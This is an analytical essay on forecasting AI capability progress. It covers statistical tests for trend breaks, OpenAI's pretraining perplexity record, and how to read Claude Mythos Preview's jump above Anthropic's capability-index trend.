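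GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that a larger final training run produces a better model. It is still consistent with the rule that more compute helps when the method stays the same, which GPT-4.5 had just confirmed. GPT-5 also doesn't show that OpenAI needed less compute overall, since Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecast based on a developer's total compute would have been much more accurate for GPT-5 than one based on the size of the final training run.

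In the equation, a tenfold saving adds 0.79 to the log-odds, slightly more than all the shared progress in the data. While only one company has the method, the gain appears in ε for its models. As reasoning methods spread to other developers, the gain moves into δ and counts as part of the fundamentals.

### OpenAI's record of its pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on part of the company's code that it had kept out of their training. These figures make it possible to look at pretraining separately.

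Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%.

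Improvement nearly stopped after GPT-4. GPT-5.2, released almost three years later in December 2025, was only slightly better. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was about level with GPT-5.5, released more than a year after it. Scores then fell quickly in 2026, to about 0.76 for the model that OpenAI credits with its breakthroughs in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

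Pachocki distinguishes between pretraining, which creates a model's underlying abilities, and the later work that draws them out, such as prompting and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers without changing its log-perplexity. OpenAI's record fits this distinction well. Its best ECI score rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5 while its pretraining scores hardly moved, so most of the rise probably came from later training and reasoning. GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, even though GPT-4.5 had better pretraining.

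OpenAI's pretraining methods may have improved despite the flat score, because the company may have used better methods to make its models smaller and cheaper instead of more accurate. Raschka wanted to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help to settle the question. Without compute figures, we can separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, but we can't tell how much of the pretraining progress came from compute and how much from methods. Pachocki attributes the faster progress of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in compute and methods, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the research.

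The acceleration may also be particular to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. As evidence, gw cited the company's president, Greg Brockman, who had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the acceleration comes from OpenAI making up for its own delay, and forecasters shouldn't extend it to the industry or far into the future.

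The measurement may also be off, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 averages 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token passage, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well overall averages 0.96. It looks worse by 0.05, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. Models could therefore have improved somewhat during the flat stretch after GPT-4, which would make the 7.1-fold acceleration too large. The tokenizer change can't explain the fall in 2026, since the models on both sides of the bend came after it.

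OpenAI says the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The small sample matters less here because every model was tested on the same text and a fall of 0.15 is large. A greater concern is that all the text is code. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the scores would improve faster than the models' general ability. OpenAI warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 do worse on code than their general abilities would suggest, because of their training data.

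Comparisons between companies are harder still, because developers use different test sets, tokenizers and training data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining curve in December. It also falls over time, but a difference in level between the two companies' curves needn't mean a difference in quality. Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If forecasters also knew how much compute went into each model, they could begin to tell whether the two companies' pretraining methods are equally efficient.

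## Tests that tell an outlier from a lasting change in the trend

Developers rarely publish the compute and methods behind a model, so when a model scores far above the trend line, forecasters often have little more than the score to work with. Statistical tests can help them decide whether the score is noise, a one-off outlier, a level shift or a slope change. No single test can distinguish all four, and most require scores from later models.

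### The range for the next model

A prediction interval is the range in which the next score should fall if the old trend still holds. For a straight line fitted to n earlier scores, its width depends on the prediction error:

prediction error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier scores from the line, x₀ is the new model's release date, x̄ is the average release date of the earlier models, and S is the sum of the squared distances between their release dates and x̄. The 1 under the root accounts for noise in the new score, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as the forecast moves further from the data.

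Suppose eight models come out at three-month intervals. Their scores lie around a line that rises 15 points a year, with a residual standard deviation (s) of 1.5 points. The eighth model is on the line at 150, so the ninth should score 153.75. Instead it scores 159.55, which is 5.8 points above the line, or 4.6 months ahead of trend. The standard error of the prediction for the ninth model is 1.5 × √(1 + 0.125 + 0.482), or 1.9 points, so the new score is about three standard errors above the line.

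Eight scores give only a rough estimate of s. To allow for this, statisticians use Student's t distribution, in which extreme results are more common than in the normal distribution. If the old trend still held, a score this far from it in either direction would occur about 2.3% of the time. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single release that the forecaster had planned to test. But a forecaster who applied the same cut-off to eight releases in a row would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm.

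Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record on its capability index. It resamples the index data 500 times, fits a trend line to the record-setting reasoning models each time, and allows for the usual scatter around the line. For a model released on 3 September 2026, the trend line gave 165.3 and the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8. A release could be 5.5 points, or almost five months, ahead of trend and still fall within the interval. The lower end is less useful because Claude Fable 5 already held the record at 162.5, so a model that scored less than that would not have set a record.

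A score outside the interval shows that something unusual has probably happened, but not which of the three effects it is.

### Refitting with and without the new model

The simplest response is to refit the line with the ninth score included, which raises the slope about 10%, from about 15 to 16.5 points a year. Fitting a separate slope to the last step, from 150 to 159.55, instead gives about 38 points a year and a slope ratio of 2.5.

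The larger figure depends on only two scores. If the eighth model had scored 1.5 points lower, the same ninth score would have given 44 points a year and a ratio of 2.9. Published ratios, such as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, also depend on which models come last in the series. METR's estimate of the trend at Anthropic in October 2026 was higher than the company's own, and a summary by Globaia attributes most of the difference to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

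The next two releases would provide much better evidence. The table shows what they would score under each effect, leaving out noise.

| Effect | Ninth model | Tenth model | Eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 159.6 | 157.5 | 161.3 |
| Level shift | 159.6 | 163.3 | 167.1 |
| Slope change to 38 points a year | 159.6 | 169.1 | 178.7 |

The tenth model's prediction error around the old line is 2.0 points, and the rows of the table are 5.8 points apart, so the tenth model would usually be enough to tell these effects apart. A milder slope change takes longer to recognise. If progress had doubled to 30 points a year after the eighth model, and the ninth had also scored 2 points higher by luck, the tenth would score 165.0, only 1.7 points more than under a level shift. The gap would grow to 5.4 points with the eleventh, so the forecaster would need about six months after the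 jump to see the difference.

A chart that includes only record-setting models can hide an outlier. In the first row of the table, the tenth model scores below the ninth and so sets no record. The chart would skip it and show a gain of 1.7 points in the six months between the ninth and eleventh models, which looks like a slowdown. Forecasters checking for a return to the old trend need to include flagship models that set no record.

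Leave-one-out refitting shows how much a result depends on any one model. The forecaster omits each model in turn and fits the line again. If the first eight scores lie exactly on the old line, omitting the ninth lowers the slope from 16.5 to 15, omitting the first raises it to 16.9, and omitting the fifth leaves it at 16.5.

For the newest model, the method adds nothing to the prediction interval, because both compare the new score with a line fitted to the others. It is more useful for older models and for more complicated results. It can also miss two unusual models that shift the slope in the same direction, because omitting one leaves the other in the data. If the tenth model is also 5.8 points above the old line, the slope for all ten models is 17.3, and it stays above 16.5 when either of the last two is omitted. Forecasters testing for one company's influence should omit all of its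 models together, as in the earlier exercise with OpenAI.

### Testing for a break

If a forecaster has a particular date in mind, the standard test is the one the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares one line through the whole period with separate lines before and after the date:

F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / k] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k)]

R is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from the single line, and R₁ and R₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines. Each line has k = 2 coefficients, its level and its slope, and n is the number of scores. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F has to be large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the better fit.

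One model after the break is not enough to fit a second line. Chow's version of the test for this situation gives an F of 9.3 in the example, which is the square of the 3.05 prediction errors and so has the same 2.3% probability. After three models at a new, higher level, the full test would typically give an F of about 7, above the 5% threshold of 4.7.

A high F can come from a change in level, a change in slope or both, so the forecaster still has to compare the two fitted lines to see which changed. A slope fitted to three quarterly scores has a standard error of about 4 points a year, compared with 0.9 for the eight earlier scores. An error of 4 points is small enough to distinguish a slope of 38 points a year from one of 15, but not 20 from 15.

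The date must also come from outside the scores, such as the day a developer introduced a new method. If the forecaster picks a date because the scores jump there, F will be misleadingly high. A test that Donald Andrews published in 1993 corrects for this by calculating F for every date in the middle of the series and comparing the largest value with a stricter threshold. In large samples without a time trend, searching the middle 70% of the data raises the 5% threshold for two coefficients from 3.0 to about 5.9. The search leaves out both ends because the lines fitted before and after a break each need several scores, so it can't find a break at the newest model.

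In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the break dates that make the lines fit the scores best, then tests whether another break improves the fit enough to justify adding it. Each additional break leaves less data for each line. Epoch AI's September figures contain only 13 record-setting reasoning models, so two breaks would leave about four models per line.

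In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found the April 2024 slope change by searching for one break at an unknown date. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the closest fit, 8 April 2024. It compared the two segments with a single line using two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra coefficients. Both favoured two segments, with evidence ratios of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. In 2,000 resampled datasets, the two segments scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

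The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also required the two segments to meet at the break, so the fit could not represent a level shift. A sudden jump in the data would have appeared partly as a steeper slope.

A more basic objection to any slope ratio on the index is that its points may not represent equal increases in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. Suppose that each ECI point above the April 2024 level represented half as much ability as a point below it. Epoch AI's speeds of 8 and 15 points a year would then become 8 and 7.5, and the acceleration would disappear. The slopes given here also come from an older method,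 because Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to a report listed in its *Our latest work*.

### How soon an acceleration becomes visible

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly a search of this kind would detect an acceleration. A typical run had 600 simulated models spread over ten years, with abilities that rose steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards. Each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues then estimated abilities from the scores alone, fitted two line segments to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

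With moderate noise, the tests detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months if every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew by a factor of 4.1 on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Speeding progress up fourfold or eightfold instead of twofold made little difference.

An event at one developer most resembles the runs in which only some models accelerated. Ho and colleagues detected an acceleration 27% faster when it affected all models than when it affected a minority, which they give as 25% of models in the main text and 10% in the appendix. The 27% figure probably understates the delay for a single developer, because if rivals don't follow, the forecaster has to wait for more releases from one company, which may be months apart.

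The method's main weakness is false alarms. When the invented data contained no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method catches every real case, a positive result raises that probability to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further study.

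On the real data available in late 2025, the search found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. The method would therefore have missed what is now the best-known acceleration in the series. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false alarms.

### Testing curves on later data

A curve with enough coefficients can fit almost any set of past scores, so a better test is how well it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. In expanding-window validation, the forecaster fits a curve to the early data, predicts the next few months and records the error, then adds one more score to the data and repeats. The usual measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives extra weight to large misses.

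The nine-model example shows how much the choice affects forecast error. The table gives the root mean square error, in points, of four methods of forecasting the tenth and eleventh models, again leaving out noise.

| Forecast | If the ninth was an outlier | If the level shifted | If the slope changed to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old line | 0 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| Refit one line to all nine scores | 2.8 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
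| Old slope, starting from the ninth score | 5.8 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Slope of the last step | 14.8 | 9.2 | 0 |

Refitting a single line is never the best choice, but it misses by only about 3 points under either an outlier or a level shift. Extending the slope of the last step is right only if progress has sped up that much. Validation can't show which of these forecasts is best on the day of the ninth release, because the scores needed to check them don't exist yet. It also favours the old line for some time after a real break, since most of the validation windows come from before the break.

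Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used expanding-window validation to compare eight curves on four measures of ability. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models write code. These are the eight curves, ordered roughly from the slowest growth to the fastest:

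| Curve | Equation or method | Future progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant speed within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC favours a break | Constant speed after any break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speed rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises steadily |
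| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speed rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speed rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the result didn't depend on which models it counted. The first version included only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third took the best score available on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between successive records. Without the last two versions, which used daily data, a period with many releases would have counted for more than a quiet one.

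The first training window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI measured errors for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance so that it couldn't pick the period with the most striking result.

Epoch AI then ran a leave-one-out check on the ranking of the curves. For each combination of measure and data preparation, it dropped one model at a time, or one continuous tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

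Three measures (the ECI, time horizons and mathematics) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance (a level shift) and then improved two to three times as fast as other models (a slope change). The lines Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 show the jump. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

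However, a forecaster in the autumn of 2024 couldn't have drawn the second line, because even by April 2025, seven months after the first reasoning model to set a record, only four had done so. The study shows that the split describes the period well in hindsight, but recognising it at the time would have been harder.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

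The three positive results also overlap. The mathematics measure uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock AIME, all of which are in the ECI. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have tried hardest to improve. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. The study is therefore good evidence of acceleration in those two fields, but weaker evidence that AI ability as a whole has accelerated.

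Epoch AI also could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration, because several of the faster curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. These curves barely differ over six months. A curve whose slope rises by 2 points a year every year is only 0.25 points ahead of a straight line after six months, but 25 points ahead after five years. Testing six-month forecasts therefore does little to show which curve to use for the 2030s.

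### Has growth already peaked?

None of those eight curves levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. They used the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

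Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are squared in minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 160-minute horizon counts nine times as much as doubling GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes. The newest models therefore largely determine the shape of the sigmoid, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. The sigmoid also has three coefficients to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data they had used to fit them.

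Later models provide a proper test of the sigmoid. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were between 90 and 110 minutes, so an inflection point then would put the ceiling at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, and the METR results published by Epoch AI give it a horizon of 289 minutes. Its interval, 109 to 1,225 minutes, is too wide to rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is well above 200 minutes. METR had enlarged its set of tasks by then, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

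METR's long-run exponential also did badly. Counting back from Kwa and colleagues' central date of mid-2029, at one doubling every 207 days, gives a horizon of only about two hours for November 2025. The sigmoid gives nearly three hours, slightly closer to Claude Opus 4.5's result. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, in which horizons doubled about every four months, gave the best forecast, although Kwa and colleagues had trusted it least. Starting from o3, it gives 5.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

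Ge and colleagues were right that exponential forecasts are fragile, since choosing different years changes the forecast by a factor of two or more within months, but they were wrong about the direction of the error, at least until early 2026. They said they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

They also offered an explanation for how a plateau could follow years of apparently exponential growth. In their second model, total ability depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

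horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base model's sigmoid passes its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning sigmoid passes its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing rapidly until the last of them flattens. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as developers keep finding new methods. The fitted curve stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026. That exponential reaches only four to five hours by then, so the fitted curve was also too low for Claude Opus 4.6. This error counts against the fitted numbers, but progress could still depend on a succession of methods.

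A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. If the faster pace lasted exactly three years and the old one then resumed, horizons would be 37 times as long as on the old trend, a gain equal to a little over three years of progress at the old pace. For forecasts of later dates, the change in slope would then amount to a one-time rise in level.

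## Claude Mythos Preview, a release above its maker's trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. The model scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on a capability index. The company published an analysis of the jump the same day and has since scored four more models on the index, so forecasters can compare that analysis with the later scores.

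### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI uses the same formula as Epoch AI's index and covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal data with the public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

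Anthropic uses the highest-scoring setting for each of its models and drops any model that didn't set a company record. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. Putting the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed fairly stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, because the break at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anthropic didn't publish the ratios from either check, so outsiders can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview looked by comparison. It published most of the scores only as points on a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from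 Anthropic's Internal ECI* starts with values read off the plot.

Later in April, Anthropic reported the size of the jump in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through the company's eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which put it 5.1 months ahead of trend.

The score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and only a few helped to locate it on the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, puts Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, which probably makes them too narrow. With a plain average, leaving out a random fifth of the items moves the result only about half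 as much as choosing a whole new set would. If the same holds for the AECI, the lower end of the interval should be about 153.5, almost back on the old trend line. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

### Why the breakpoint changes the answer

With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic's chart shows progress speeding up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it shows progress speeding up from 15.7 to 67.4. A single jump can produce both results:

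slope ratio ≈ 1 + (months ahead of trend) / (months since the breakpoint)

In the formula, the 1 represents the old trend, and the fraction is the jump divided by the time since the break. Mythos Preview came out 2.0 months after Opus 4.6 and 4.4 months after Opus 4.5. With the break at those releases, the formula gives ratios of 3.6 and 2.2, respectively, for a model 5.1 months ahead of trend, roughly in line with the published range. A breakpoint one year earlier would give 1.4.

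A level shift therefore produces a slope ratio well above 1 even if the speed of progress never changes, and the ratio is highest when the breakpoint is most recent. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only two months apart, so each point of error in the newer score also changes the later slope by 6 points a year. Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upwards, but said it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

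### Did AI speed up the research?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one, so the company had to decide whether AI-driven research had caused the bend. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that AI hadn't doubled the speed of progress, and gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. This evidence is also the hardest to check because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

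Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. The dates support this, because the first version entered wide internal use on 24 February, 19 days after the public release of Opus 4.6. But this only shows that Mythos Preview didn't cause its own jump, and older models could still have sped up the research.

Outsiders can test the argument from productivity more easily. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two. Doubling the speed would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain makes progress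 about 1.3 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a fourfold gain would have a larger effect, making progress about 1.75 times as fast. On the same power rule, a gain of 5.6 times would double the speed, so Anthropic would be much closer to its threshold than it believes. But the models that helped build Mythos Preview were weaker. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers put their median gain from Opus 4.6 at twofold, which would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast even on Greenblatt's figures. Greenblatt also thinks staff overestimate their gains, and puts the real gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times. His figures therefore support Anthropic's conclusion about this release but weaken its argument about the future.

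Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that they are subject to selection bias because it looked mainly at the positive claims.

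### Ahead of Anthropic's trend, near the industry's

Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models. Ramez Naam converted the scores to the public ECI to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's and Google's models too. Such a conversion fits a line to the scores of models that appear on both indexes, then uses that line to estimate the missing public score. On Naam's chart, the model was close to the industry trend.

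*How good is Mythos?*, published on the blog Point Estimate in May 2026, repeats the conversion and gets 161, 1.6 months ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to four months ahead. It also calculates a score directly from the public benchmarks that Epoch AI uses, which comes to 160.4, or one month ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few missing tests raises this score to 161.5, or two months ahead.

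Naam's conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't independent evidence. It may also be inaccurate, because Naam's value for Claude 3 Opus doesn't seem to match Epoch AI's. Todd had also heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the converted score too high.

Mythos Preview can be five months ahead of Anthropic's trend and still close to the industry's, because Anthropic had been behind the industry. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index in February. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended backwards at 14 points a year, gives 157.2 for that date and 159.6 for early April. If 161 is the right score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic went from 2.0 points below the industry line to 1.4 points above it, and more than half of that 3.4-point gain was catching up.

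Epoch AI has since given Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, about half a point above the same line in June. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the line, which slightly biases the comparison towards a close match, but the result still supports Naam's reading.

Mythos Preview's lead over the industry also depends on which release date is used. Forecasters date other models by their general release, but Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners. Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could use, came out two months later, and counting from that date removes most of the lead.

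Todd would still watch Anthropic's index, the AECI, for early signs that AI research is being automated. His best guess is that it contains more coding tasks and more multi-step tasks that the model does by itself, whereas mathematics has more influence on the public index among the best models. Coding skills matter more for automating AI research. The public index is the better guide for forecasting the industry frontier.

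### Seven months ahead in cyber, or less than one

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills, and outside estimates of those skills differ widely. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model 0.75 months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks, and 2.6 months ahead at the 90th percentile. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts it 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The ranges don't overlap, so random error in the fitted trend lines probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

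Part of the gap exists because testers used different versions of the model. Some had an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Microsoft's result, part of the lower estimate, came from the early checkpoint. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that the models try to break into. No model had completed it when *How good is Mythos?* came out, but the institute later reported that the April version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

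The lower estimate also relied on easier tests. On CyberGym, in which models reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this result as the best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI thinks flaws in the benchmark leave the best models little room to score higher, so CyberGym can't show a large lead. Newer benchmarks leave more room for higher scores. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for increasingly powerful attacks on a browser component, Anthropic reports scores of 9.9 for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks later.

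The two methods also combine benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* fits a separate trend to each benchmark and takes the median lead, so a very large lead on one or two tests hardly affects the result. Epoch AI puts about fifteen benchmarks on a single scale, as in the ECI, and much of the jump comes from four of them.

Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for the version that partners received, but it applies mainly to exploits, which are working attacks on a known weakness. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Companies with access to the model reported far more weaknesses in April and May, but Anthropic had also given those companies up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

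### What could have caused the jump

Todd thought Mythos Preview might be a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. He considered these explanations more plausible than a lasting acceleration.

Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd infers that it is probably about five times as large. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's supply of chips that training took about 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly in line with the long-run growth of the industry's largest training runs, so the run may have been unusual only for Anthropic. Todd argues that a company can't keep increasing its compute this fast. An early increase brings future progress forward, and the next models should then improve more slowly until progress is back on the old trend.

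Mythos Preview's strength in particular fields probably made the jump look larger on some measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, it was ten months ahead of trend. It scored 93.9%, but OpenAI had found at least 16% of the problems to be faulty, so a model that hadn't memorised answers should score about 84% at most. Anthropic denied that memorisation was a primary cause of the model's gains on such tests, but *How good is Mythos?* argues that the denial is hard to reconcile with this score. On other tests, Mythos Preview was only 1.2 months ahead of trend at answering expert-level academic questions, on trend at operating a computer, and slightly behind GPT-5.5 on a mixed set of tasks done through typed commands.

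A lasting acceleration could have come from Mythos Preview learning general skills in planning and correcting its own errors, which would make ever longer tasks easier, or from AI starting to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. In either case, the next models should have moved further above the old trend line.

### What later Claude models showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its larger size, since the Opus models belong to a cheaper class. Opus 4.8, released in late May, was also on the old trend. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored it at 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Neither Opus model changed the published slope ratios, because Anthropic's method leaves out models that don't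 set a company record.

Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July provided a stronger test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports an AECI score of 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. The table shows the scores expected under each effect, starting from Mythos Preview's June score of 158.9 and assuming that score was 5.8 points above the old line.

| | Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July |
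|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 155.5 | 157.1 |
| Level shift | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| Slope change to 28.8 points a year | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| Slope change to 67.4 points a year | 170.5 | 178.9 |
| Actual score | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

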